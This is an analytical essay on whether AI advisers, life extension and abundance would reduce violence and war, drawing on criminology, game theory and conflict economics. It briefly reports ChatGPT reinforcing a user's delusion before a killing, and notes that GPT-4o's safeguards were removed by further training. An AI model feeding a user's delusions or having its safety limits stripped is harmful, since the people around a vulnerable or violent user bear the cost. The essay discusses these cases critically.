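Several people have used chatbots before committing violence. In January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself after months of talking to ChatGPT, which had supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content, and had considered telling the police but decided the danger did not look imminent.

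Cases in which a chatbot or its maker prevented violence are harder to find. Anthropic banned the Yemeni soldiers who had been using Claude for missile-guidance software, which may have slowed them down, but they could have switched to another model. In 2025 a thirteen-year-old boy in Florida asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. His school's monitoring software flagged the question, and police arrested him. He said he had been joking, so the intervention may not have prevented any violence.

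These cases can't show whether chatbots make violence more or less common. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so some of them would commit murder even if it influenced nobody. Police also read an attacker's conversations after an attack, but nobody reads those of a man who told a chatbot how much he hated his brother and then calmed down. To find out, we would have to know how many people attacked someone because of a chatbot and how many held back because of one.

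### Restraint without improvement

Companies can respond to such cases by making their assistants refuse more requests. Giubilini and Savulescu propose something similar. They realise that an adviser that followed its user's principles would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so they would add "moral filters" that stop it from advising on, for example, killing or stealing.

If an assistant refuses to help a man poison his brother, the brother is safer, but the man is no more moral. He still wants his brother dead and may look for another way to kill him. Refusals could therefore reduce violence without making premises 1 and 2 true. An assistant that obeys makes its user better at getting whatever he wants, so it would reduce violence only if he already had peaceful aims.

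Restraint can still do a lot of good, because people's intentions often change. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Murderous anger may often pass too, in which case an assistant that delayed an attack by one night could prevent it. Such a delay would do much less to stop someone with a settled plan and plenty of time.

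Filters would also hinder people with good reasons to fight. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing is sometimes right and that their adviser would be no use in such cases, at least at first. They think these cases are very rare, which is true in a peaceful country but not in an occupied one. The young woman deciding whether to join the resistance would get no help from it. If the filter made an exception for just wars, soldiers on both sides would say it applied to them.

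An assistant could try to change its user's mind as well as refuse to help him. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that their adviser might eventually become a persuader, and Costello's experiments suggest that an assistant would be good at correcting factual mistakes. It might convince the angry man that his brother did not forge the will. If the brother did forge it, the assistant would have to persuade the man to settle for a lawsuit. Cheng's candid AI may have done something similar when people talked to it about their own conflicts, but probably few of them were close to murder. The man would also have to keep listening, and if he can choose among assistants, he may leave the one that argues with him for one that tells him he is right.

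Refusals also depend on safeguards that can be removed or weakened. The researchers who removed GPT-4o's safeguards did it by training the model further, and the owner of an open-weight model can do the same. A company could also loosen its own rules to win customers, or a government could order it to.

If the safeguards disappeared after twenty years, people would have to rely on their own self-control again, and those whose assistants had always calmed their quarrels might never have learned to do it themselves. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries about people losing the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Nobody has studied AI users for long enough to know whether they will.

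## Whether longer lives make people more peaceful

Longer lives could give people two selfish reasons to avoid violence. First, they would have more to lose. A man who dies in a knife fight at 30 today loses about fifty years of life, but he might lose a thousand if medicine could stop ageing. Second, people could become more cooperative, because someone who will deal with his neighbours for centuries has good reason not to make enemies of them.

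Both arguments depend on medicine that doesn't exist yet. Bozrova reports in *From snake oil to biohacking* (2026) that scientists still can't say whether medicine will ever extend life by much. TRT World's *Xi, Putin, and the 150-year lifespan* cites a study in which life expectancy in the world's longest-lived populations rose by only 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019. Amodei expects AI to speed up these gains enough to double the human lifespan.

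### How much more people would have to lose

Most people care less about distant years than about near ones, so a man whose remaining life grows from 50 years to 1,000 probably won't feel that he has twenty times as much to lose. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, he values a year of life a decade from now about 74 per cent as much as the present one, and a year a century from now about 5 per cent as much.

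He stands to lose the sum of his remaining years, each discounted to its value today. If the discount rate is r and he has N years left, the sum is (1 − e^(−rN)) / r, measured in present years.

| Discount rate | 50 years left | 1,000 years left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,900% |
| 1% | 39.3 | 100.0 | 154% |
| 3% | 25.9 | 33.3 | 29% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10.0 | under 1% |

If a man with 50 years left discounts his future at 3 per cent a year, 950 extra years raise what he has to lose by 29 per cent. At 10 per cent they add almost nothing, because even if he lives for ever, the discounted total can never exceed ten present years (1/r, where r is the discount rate). He would have far more to lose if he became more patient. If his discount rate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, the total would rise from 9.9 to 25.9 present years, even with only 50 years left.

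Life extension would most increase how much old people have to lose, but few of them get into violent fights. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, a woman of 75 with ten years left has the equivalent of 8.6 present years to lose, and another thousand years of life would nearly quadruple that.

A longer life also does little to make prison more frightening. If people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, a ten-year sentence that starts today has a present value of 8.6 lost years, whether the prisoner would otherwise live to 80 or to 1,000. Only death and life imprisonment become more severe. Having more to lose can be a reason to use violence as well as to avoid it. Someone with a thousand years left may be less willing to fight over an insult but quicker to shoot a burglar.

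### How impatient offenders are

Young offenders seem to discount the future much more steeply than 10 per cent a year. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, followed 64,073 young people in Florida arrested before they turned 17. At 18, Floridians move from the juvenile courts to the adult ones, and Lee and McCrary estimated that the average time in custody after an arrest then rises from about 63 days to 207. Little else changes overnight, so an offender who thinks ahead should commit fewer crimes from his 18th birthday onwards.

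Offending fell by only about 2 per cent at 18, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 11 per cent. The fall was similarly small for violent and property crime. In Lee and McCrary's model, a youth who valued next year 95 per cent as much as this year would have cut his offending by more than 90 per cent. Their central estimate fits the model only if he values next year about 2 per cent as much as this year, though the statistical uncertainty allows for more patience. At 2 per cent, he would value an endless life about as much as three months of the present.

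Lee and McCrary acknowledge that young people may underestimate the penalties, in which case they could be ignorant as well as impatient. Other offenders have responded more strongly to the threat of prison. In 2006 Italy released many prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of his old sentence on top of the new one. Francesco Drago and colleagues found that former prisoners whose expected sentences were 10 per cent longer reoffended about 7 per cent less in the first seven months. These former prisoners knew exactly how much extra time they faced and had recently experienced prison.

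Longer lives would restrain some people, but probably not the impulsive young men who commit a large share of assaults, unless longer lives also made them patient.

### Where men die young

Longer lives might make people more peaceful by making them more patient. Impatience could be a sensible response to a short life expectancy. A person with a 2 per cent chance of being killed each year should discount the future by two percentage points a year more than someone in no danger, since he may not be there to enjoy it.

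Wilson and Daly (1997), in *Life expectancy, economic inequality, homicide, and reproductive timing in Chicago neighbourhoods*, compared male life expectancy with homicide rates. Between 1988 and 1993, the homicide rate in the worst neighbourhood was more than a hundred times the rate in the best, and neighbourhoods where men died young had far more homicides. Murders shorten lives, which accounts for part of this link, so Wilson and Daly recalculated male life expectancy without homicide deaths, leaving other causes of death unchanged. It still ranged from 54 to 77 years and was still closely linked to homicide.

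Wilson and Daly think that young men who don't expect to grow old care less about the future and take more risks to win status. But neighbourhoods where men die at 54 are also poor, and poverty could cause both the early deaths and the murders. Median household income did not improve the prediction of murder rates once they had accounted for life expectancy and inequality, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But poverty could still be the cause, because life expectancy may simply measure hardship better than income does. It reflects many years of bad housing, addiction and unemployment, whereas income reflects only one point in time. Violence could also shorten lives in ways that excluding homicides from life expectancy doesn't correct for, for example by keeping people indoors or driving doctors away.

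The pattern is similar in London, where murder is much rarer. *Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods* (McLaughlin and Pound, 2024) compared 533 electoral wards using police records of violent crime and ambulance crews' records of assaults. Male life expectancy and inequality predicted violence in both sets of records. Average income didn't reliably improve the predictions, except for assaults on women.

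It is risky to predict the effects of very long lives from differences between neighbourhoods. In the London figures, a ward where men lived 1 per cent longer had about 8 per cent less violent crime. If that relationship held up to any life expectancy, raising it from 80 to 150 would abolish more than 99 per cent of violence, which is not believable. The extra years would also come at a different stage of life. A boy in the worst parts of Chicago saw men die in middle age, and better medicine might have given him reason to expect to reach 60. A boy who already expects to reach 85 would learn much less from hearing that he could reach 150.

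### When a long future makes cooperation pay

The second argument for premise 4 comes from the theory of repeated games. Suppose two neighbours play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year, and if one cheats, the other cheats every year after that. Each year, both get R = 3 if they cooperate and P = 1 if they both cheat, while a lone cheat gets T = 5.

Let δ be the weight that a neighbour gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If he always cooperates, his payoffs are worth

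R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If he cheats now, he gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. The top of the fraction is what he gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between his payoff from cheating a trusting neighbour and his payoff when both keep cheating. He will keep cooperating if next year matters at least half as much to him as this year.

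Longer lives hardly change δ, which depends on how patient he is and on the chance that he and his neighbour will both still be there next year. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country already has a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving the year, and even at 90 the chance is above 80 per cent. Neighbours are much more likely to stop dealing with each other because one of them moves away than because one dies. How often they meet matters too. A youth who values next year at 2 per cent of this year fails the test if he sees somebody once a year, but he values next week at about 93 per cent of this week, so he passes easily if they meet every week.

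A longer life does help in one way, because without ageing people would seldom know that they were near death. A man who knows he is dying has no future payoffs from his dealings to protect, so a neighbour who also knows has less reason to trust him.

Even when δ is high enough to sustain cooperation, two neighbours who both expect to be cheated will go on cheating each other. In the British experiments by Proto and colleagues, the payoffs made the required δ only 0.08, yet cooperation was low even with a 50 per cent chance of another round. The condition also assumes that the victim can retaliate. If he is dead, relatives, friends or the courts have to do it for him, so a murderer who thinks nobody will find out has little to fear from a long future.

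### Old minds in young bodies

Longer lives might reduce violence simply because older people commit less of it. Offending rises steeply in the teens, peaks in the late teens or early twenties, and then falls for the rest of life, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. Victims tend to be young as well. *A population-based study of homicide deaths in Ontario, Canada* found that men aged 15 to 29 bore the heaviest burden between 1999 and 2012.

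If everyone lived to 150, people over 30 would make up much more of the population. In a country where births stay constant and everyone lives to 80, people aged 15 to 29 are 19 per cent of the population. They would be 10 per cent if everyone lived to 150 and 1.5 per cent if everyone lived to 1,000. Violence per head would therefore fall even if young men behaved as they do today. But the number of attacks would stay the same, because there would be as many young men as before. That number would fall only if people also had fewer children.

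The argument that longer lives would make people more peaceful assumes that a man whose body has stayed 25 for a century behaves like an old man. If people become gentler because their bodies age, rejuvenation could give them back the tempers they had when they were young, despite their experience.

Bodily decline can't be the main reason that offending starts to fall, since most men are at least as strong at 28 as at 18. Many people suspect testosterone, but when Shawn Geniole and colleagues pooled experiments in 2020, they found that giving people testosterone had no reliable effect on their aggression. More likely causes include the brain's development, which continues into the twenties, and the jobs, marriages and children that give men a reason to stay home. A treatment that restored muscles and arteries wouldn't reverse the brain's development or take away people's children.

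Rejuvenation might, however, restart some of the competition that gets young men into fights. Wilson and Daly connect male violence with rivalry for status and partners. Most men now stop competing this way in middle age, but a man who was still fit and attractive at 140 could still be looking for a new wife. This is a guess, since nobody has yet rejuvenated people.

### Ageing countries and war

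Ageing populations also seem to be less warlike. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Age of Peace*, developing countries with a "youth bulge", in which more than 40 per cent of people are between 15 and 29, are 2.5 times as prone to internal conflict as countries with fewer young people. *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern for conflict between states. The risk is about a quarter to a third below its peak once a country's median age passes 30, life expectancy passes 75 and fertility drops below two births per woman.

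In his review of the study (*Article Review 126*), Cincotta (2019) notes that even at its peak, a country's chance of entering a conflict in any given year was only about 4 in 1,000. He finds the trend convincing but doubts that anyone can tell what causes it. Since the 1970s, countries have most often become stable liberal democracies at a median age of about 29, so the effect of an older population on peace is hard to separate from the effect of democracy.

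Brooks and colleagues suggest four reasons why countries become more peaceful as their populations age. Old countries have fewer potential soldiers, they spend their money on pensions and care, older people are less keen on war, and parents with few children are more reluctant to lose one. Rejuvenation would remove the first two, because healthy 90-year-olds could serve in the infantry and wouldn't need pensions. So countries that have aged in the ordinary way are a poor guide to countries whose citizens never grow frail.

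The remaining two causes, older people's attitudes and smaller families, might still apply. Mark Haas, a co-author of the study, argues in Foreign Affairs that leaders as well as citizens become more likely to prefer peace as they age. One striking exception is Vladimir Putin, who was 69 when he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that ageing powers with slowing economies may risk war before their position gets worse, according to bne IntelliNews' *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming*. Their examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in the late 1930s. But both countries had young populations at the time, so these cases are evidence about stalled growth rather than ageing.

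The sociologist Marc Sommers objects to the youth-bulge theory itself. As New Security Beat reports, he points out that the vast majority of young men in countries with youthful populations are peaceful, and in 2011 he listed seven such countries in Africa that had negotiated an end to their wars. One of them, South Sudan, was in a civil war again within three years. Sommers is right that most young men are peaceful, but a country can have a civil war even if only a few per cent of them fight.

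### Rulers who never die

In September 2025 a live microphone caught Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. For many people, the most worrying thing about life extension is that tyrants could live longer, because death has been one of the few reliable ways to end their rule.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states have trouble lasting because they eventually need a new leader. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives Nikita Khrushchev's reversal of many of Stalin's policies as another example. If Stalin and Mao had never aged, people in their countries might have waited much longer for relief.

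However, an autocrat's death usually changes less than people hope. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when autocrats left in other ways. The people around a dead ruler generally owe their positions to the system, so they agree on a successor and keep it going.

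This is only partly reassuring, because a regime can survive and still kill fewer people. Communist parties stayed in power after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, so both would count as continuity, but people in Soviet labour camps were far better off under Khrushchev than under Stalin.

A better reply to the worry is that most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from old age. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two-thirds of them. But rulers who survive the early years are harder to remove. Kendall-Taylor told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023) that rulers with highly personal power who have lasted about twenty years most often leave by dying in office.

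Small differences in a dictator's yearly risk of losing power would matter a great deal over a century. A dictator who didn't age and had a 5 per cent risk each year would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a hundred years. If he cut the risk to 1 per cent, his chance would be 37 per cent. Over time, the remaining dictators would increasingly be the ones who were best at keeping power. A long life would give a dictator good reason to avoid a nuclear war, but it would also give him more reason to shoot protesters if he expected his successors to kill him.

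*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on a website that supports life extension, replies that it would be wrong to withhold a cure for a fatal disease from everybody just to ensure that one dictator died of it. That is a good argument for developing the cure, but it doesn't make the dictator less dangerous. Term limits would solve the problem in countries that enforce them, but they can be abolished, as China's limit on presidential terms was in 2018.

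### Grudges and martyrs

Ordinary people who lived for centuries could also keep their hatreds for centuries. A man whose village was burned in 1948 might still be demanding revenge in 2400. In theory, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation, but carrying it out after a single misunderstanding would be ruinous. Cincotta notes that ethnic and territorial conflicts, unlike revolutions, have little or no connection with the age of a country's population, so getting older doesn't seem to make people give up a claim to their land.

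But death doesn't reliably end grudges either, because parents pass them on. Serbian nationalists in 1989 were invoking a battle their ancestors had fought in 1389. People who had lived through the battle might at least have remembered how horrible it was. Such memories don't guarantee peace, though, since Hitler spent four years in the trenches of the First World War and then started another world war.

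Long lives might also slow down moral change. An opponent of life extension quoted on Econlib thinks it is extremely important to society that each generation replaces the last, and recalls the saying that economics advances one funeral at a time. If the moral Flynn effect is real, part of the improvement came from younger people replacing their elders, and longer lives would delay that replacement. But people also change their minds while they're alive. In the United States, support for same-sex marriage rose much too quickly for deaths and births to explain, and people with superintelligent advisers might change their minds even faster.

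Premise 4 is weakest for attackers who intend to die. Many mass shooters expect to be killed, and a suicide bomber has already decided that his cause is worth more than his life. Better health and longer lives might reduce the number of people who attack out of despair, but they would do little to deter those who attack out of conviction, such as a bomber who expects eternity in paradise. When Ginges and colleagues added a life of peace and prosperity to a hypothetical deal, the settlers who held their land sacred became angrier.

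## Whether abundance removes the motives for violence

Premise 5, that abundance removes motives for violence, is most convincing for a hungry man who robs a shop. But people also fight over things that abundance can't supply. A man who hits someone for laughing at him wants respect, which is partly a wish to rank above somebody else. Economists call rank a positional good, because its value depends on having more of it than other people have. However rich a country becomes, only a tenth of its people can be in the top tenth. Other things are scarce because there is only one of them, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem or the French presidency.

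### Want and standing

Many killings have little to do with material need. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang studied 588 homicides committed in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952. He attributed more than a third to minor quarrels, which might start with an insult or a shove, and fewer than one in ten to robbery.

Giving people money doesn't seem to make them much less violent either, at least in rich places. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2023 that Swedes who won large sums in lotteries were no less likely to be convicted of a crime afterwards. Their results rule out an effect a fifth as large as the gap between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2020 Brett Watson and colleagues found that property crime fell by 8 per cent in the four weeks after the payment, while violent crime did not change. But few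 people in Sweden or Alaska are desperate, so money might reduce violence more where people are poorer.

Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan tested this in Monrovia, Liberia, with 999 men, many of whom lived by theft or selling drugs. They randomly gave the men $200, eight weeks of group therapy, both or neither. In therapy, the men practised controlling their anger, planning ahead and behaving like ordinary members of society. Cash alone and therapy alone both reduced crime and violence at first, but the effects faded within a year. Men who received therapy and then cash committed much less crime and violence for at least a year, and a follow-up found that they were still committing less crime ten years later.

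This is some of the best evidence for a version of the moral-improvement argument. A superintelligence could perhaps offer everyone good therapy, and an AI-driven economy could pay for the grants. But the therapy worked on self-control and habits more than on moral reasoning, and all the men had agreed to take part. The results suggest that abundance alone would have only a brief effect.

Abundance could even increase violence over status if some people became much richer than others. Wilson and Daly argue that young men take more risks for status where incomes are unequal. In 2002 Pablo Fajnzylber, Daniel Lederman and Norman Loayza compared 39 countries and found that homicide was more common in the more unequal ones and tended to rise within a country when inequality rose. But unequal countries often have many poor people, and William Pridemore reported in 2011 that inequality no longer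 predicted homicide once he accounted for poverty, which he measured by infant mortality.

Canada is a useful place to test whether inequality or poverty better explains homicide, because its richer provinces used to be its more unequal ones. Daly, Wilson and Shawn Vasdev found in 2001 that homicide rates were still higher in the more unequal provinces, which is hard to explain by poverty. Canada has only ten provinces, though, so I consider this weak evidence.

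The dispute matters because AI could end poverty and widen inequality at the same time. Homicide should then fall if poverty drives it, as Pridemore argues, but might rise if inequality does, as Daly and Wilson argue. People with plenty of free time could also find more ways to earn respect, which might prevent that rise. For example, a man with a dull job and a small flat could be respected as the best chess player in his town.

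### Why wars are hard to explain

Wars usually destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why the two sides don't avoid this destruction by agreeing in advance to roughly the division the war would produce.

Suppose countries A and B both want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. On average, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the shares c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

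p − c_A and p + c_B.

This range is c_A + c_B wide, so a peaceful bargain exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that leaders don't seek risk and that they bear the costs themselves. Fearon accepts that many rulers leave the costs to soldiers and citizens, but he asks why even sensible leaders who consider every cost might fight.

Greater wealth narrows the range and makes peace harder if the winner of a war could take the wealth, but widens the range and makes peace easier if the war would destroy it. If the prize grows to 1,000 and war still costs each side 20, each expects 480 from fighting, and the range shrinks from 40 per cent of the prize to 4 per cent. But suppose the prize is still an island worth 100, and both countries have become so rich that a war would cost each of them 200. Each would then expect to lose 150 by fighting, so both would rather give up the whole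 island than go to war.

### Hidden strength

Two countries can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war because each has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight. Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by going to war. If both are certain they would win, each expects 100 − 20 = 80 from war, and no division of 100 can give them 80 each.

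They can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose A doesn't know how much war would cost B. There is a three in four chance that it would cost B 40, in which case B would accept 10 to avoid it, and a one in four chance that it would cost B only 10, in which case B would insist on 40. If A offers 40, B will certainly accept and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, it has a three in four chance of keeping 90 and a one in four chance of a war worth 30 to it, for an average of 75. So A offers 10 and risks war. B can't prevent this by saying that war would cost it only 10, because it would say that even if the cost were 40. A would make the same choice if the prize and the costs of war were all a thousand times larger.

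Superintelligent advisers could reduce some disagreements about who would win a war. Fearon notes that two sides may disagree simply because wars are too complicated to predict, and he suspects that this complexity matters more than secrets about military strength. Two countries with excellent advisers and the same facts should make similar forecasts.

Secrets are harder to deal with. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russian leaders badly underestimated the Japanese forces. The Japanese couldn't correct them by announcing how good their army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining their plan to win would have made it less likely to work. An AI that both governments trusted might have inspected the plans and reported only the odds. But each government would have had to believe that the AI wouldn't leak its secrets and that the other side had shown the AI everything.

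Better information doesn't always make peace more likely. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Many civil wars also go on for years after each side has learned how strong the other is. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### Promises nobody can rely on

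In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from a peaceful deal but can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely rely on a truce. The threat of later retaliation can keep neighbours honest when they deal with each other every year, but it doesn't protect the gunslingers because the victim would be dead.

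The same thing can happen to countries if striking first is a big enough advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first wins the prize of 100 four times out of five, and loses 20 in the fighting either way. An attack is then worth 60 to either side, so no peaceful split of the 100 can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes more dangerous.

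A more common problem is that one side is becoming stronger. Suppose A and B divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. B has an even chance of winning now, but from next year A would win 80 per cent of the time. If B attacks now, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year. If B waits, A might give it the whole 100 this year, but from next year A could expect 64 a year from a war and would accept no less in peace, leaving B with at most 36 a year. A would like to promise B more, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise.

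So B has to choose between 40 every year and 100 once followed by 36 a year. It does better to attack if it values next year at more than about 94 per cent of this year. For very patient countries, Powell shows that war is the better choice whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the income that war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. The total income doesn't appear in the condition, so making both countries ten times richer would not prevent the war. Patience makes it more likely, which is awkward for premise 4. If longer lives made leaders care more about the distant future, a declining country would have more reason to attack while it still could.

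Fearon thinks this kind of fear made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, because Russia was growing stronger. Verification wouldn't have helped much, since the Germans could know without discovering Russia's secret intentions that a stronger Russia would demand more in the Balkans.

A rising country can sometimes reassure its rivals by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let each other take compensating territory. Superintelligent negotiators might find more such deals. Two countries might even hand their weapons to a system that refused to break a treaty, but this would work only if neither government could replace the system. AI could also make the problem worse, since a country that expected a rival to build superintelligence first would be in B's position.

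### Things that can't be shared

Some disputes are hard to settle because the prize seems impossible to divide. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because countries can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts.

Powell argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. If A and B both want a holy site and can't divide it, they could toss a coin. Each would have an even chance of getting the site, just as in a war, but without the deaths and destruction. But the loser may reject the result and fight anyway. A superintelligence could run a fair draw, but it couldn't make the loser hand over the site unless it had the power to enforce the result. People who regard the site as sacred may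 also refuse to let chance decide, and greater wealth won't help if they find offers of money insulting.

### Bad years and civil wars

There is a fair amount of evidence that economic setbacks lead to civil war, although researchers have argued about it for twenty years. Wars damage economies, so a poor economy in a country at war could result from the fighting. To avoid this problem, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, estimated the effect of economic shocks using rainfall, which affects harvests but isn't affected by wars. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they estimated that a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 points, an increase of about half. The effect was not reliably smaller in richer countries.

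Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that the result depended on changes in rainfall from one year to the next. Rainfall tends to return to normal, so a large drop may follow an unusually wet year without there being a drought. When he looked at the amount of rain in each year, he found that conflict was no more common after dry years. It was more common two years after wet ones, which makes little sense if poor harvests cause wars. He also found no reliable link between rainfall and conflict in newer data up to 2009.

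Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their estimate of the effect of economic growth on civil conflict hardly changed when they used the amount of rain. They also said that rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so the newer data couldn't test their claim. But they conceded that their results did not hold for every period and every version of the data.

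Ciccone has since found better evidence for the general idea. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) covers 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, using world prices for the crops each country exported. A typical rise in those prices (one standard deviation) cut the chance that a civil war would start by about 30 per cent. An earlier study had found no such effect, which Ciccone attributes to its use of export shares that changed over time, mixing changes in price with changes in how much countries sold.

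These studies are about sudden gains and losses, while premise 5 is about being rich. AI could make a country much richer on average while millions of its people lose their incomes.

### Coffee and oil

Rising incomes can also cause violence, depending on who receives them. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared Colombian districts during the country's civil war. Between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by 68 per cent. In the average coffee-growing district, this led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks and 31 per cent more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries than in districts that grew no coffee. But when the price of oil rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, this led to an extra 14 per cent increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil district.

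Coffee needs many workers, so when its price fell, wages and working hours fell too, and young men gave up less by joining an armed group. Oil needs few workers. When its price rose, most of the money went to companies and local governments, and armed groups could take it through extortion or by kidnapping politicians. Greater wealth can therefore weaken the motive to fight if it raises wages, or strengthen it if it comes as revenue that armed groups can seize.

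Other countries show a similar pattern. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 studies and found that higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand, such as some diamonds, increased it. Across all commodities, the average effect was about zero. The results for farming varied a good deal, perhaps because farms differ in size. In one of the studies, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where small farms did.

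A second trial in Liberia supports the explanation based on wages. Blattman and Jeannie Annan reported in 2016 on former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Some received farm training, tools and supplies. These men spent more time farming and less on illegal work, and they showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries when a war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. The men still waiting for a promised payment changed most, perhaps because they would have lost it by leaving.

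### If AI wealth is like oil wealth

AI could make a country rich in the way that oil does. A data centre produces a lot of value with few workers, and a government can tax it or take it over. If AI also replaced most workers, wages would no longer keep people out of armed groups, and control of the government would be worth more.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in ordinary people. They base this on what economists call the resource curse, the pattern that many countries with valuable oil or minerals do a poor job of raising ordinary people's living standards. Governments in those countries live on revenue from the resource and don't depend on taxing a productive population, so they have less reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

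The comparison with oil is imperfect. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, the usual examples of good and bad resource management, differ in too many other ways to prove much. Most of the evidence on prices and conflict also comes from poor countries with weak governments, several of them already at war. A data centre is harder to loot than a pipeline, and it is worth little without chips, electricity and people or machines to run it. Rebels in a rich country would therefore probably gain less from AI than Colombian paramilitaries gained from oil, though someone who took over the whole government could still gain a lot.

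How people share the wealth may matter more than how much there is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI might create superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but warns that fears of malicious machines have overshadowed the political and economic risks. If millions of people earned their living from small businesses that used AI, AI would resemble coffee more than oil. A guaranteed income could also replace lost wages. It would relieve poverty however the government paid it, but it would discourage people from joining a rebellion only if they expected to lose the income by joining.

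People would also have to trust the government to keep paying. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by about half. Workers today can strike or refuse to pay taxes, but those threats would be much less effective if machines did nearly all the work. This is the same commitment problem B faced when A was growing stronger. People who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to use it early, possibly by force. Powell notes that similar reasoning can explain coups and revolutions.

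Broad ownership would be a better safeguard than a yearly payment, because governments usually find it harder to confiscate shares than to cut a benefit. It would help most if people received their shares while employers still needed their work and governments still needed their taxes. A government that no longer needed either could take the shares back, unless citizens had some other way to stop it.

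## What the history of violence shows

Over the last few centuries, people in Europe and other rich regions became better schooled, longer-lived and much richer. No experiment could do this to a whole population, so this history is the closest we have to a test of the moral-improvement argument. Everyday violence fell enormously, but much of the fall came before the improvements that are supposed to explain it, and war has followed a different course.

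### Eight centuries of homicide

Historians know more about killing than about other violence, because officials have long kept records of suspicious deaths. The best-known series comes from the criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) collected about 390 local estimates of European homicide rates from more than ninety publications. One estimate uses the records of royal judges who visited London in 1278 and recorded 145 homicides since their last visit 25 years earlier. That is about six a year in a city of perhaps 40,000 people, or roughly 15 per 100,000. Most of the killings began as quarrels.

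Other estimates come from coroners' inquests, trials and lists of people whom towns had banished for killing someone. For the last 150 years or so, Eisner could mostly use national death and crime statistics. His averages for each period are:

| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
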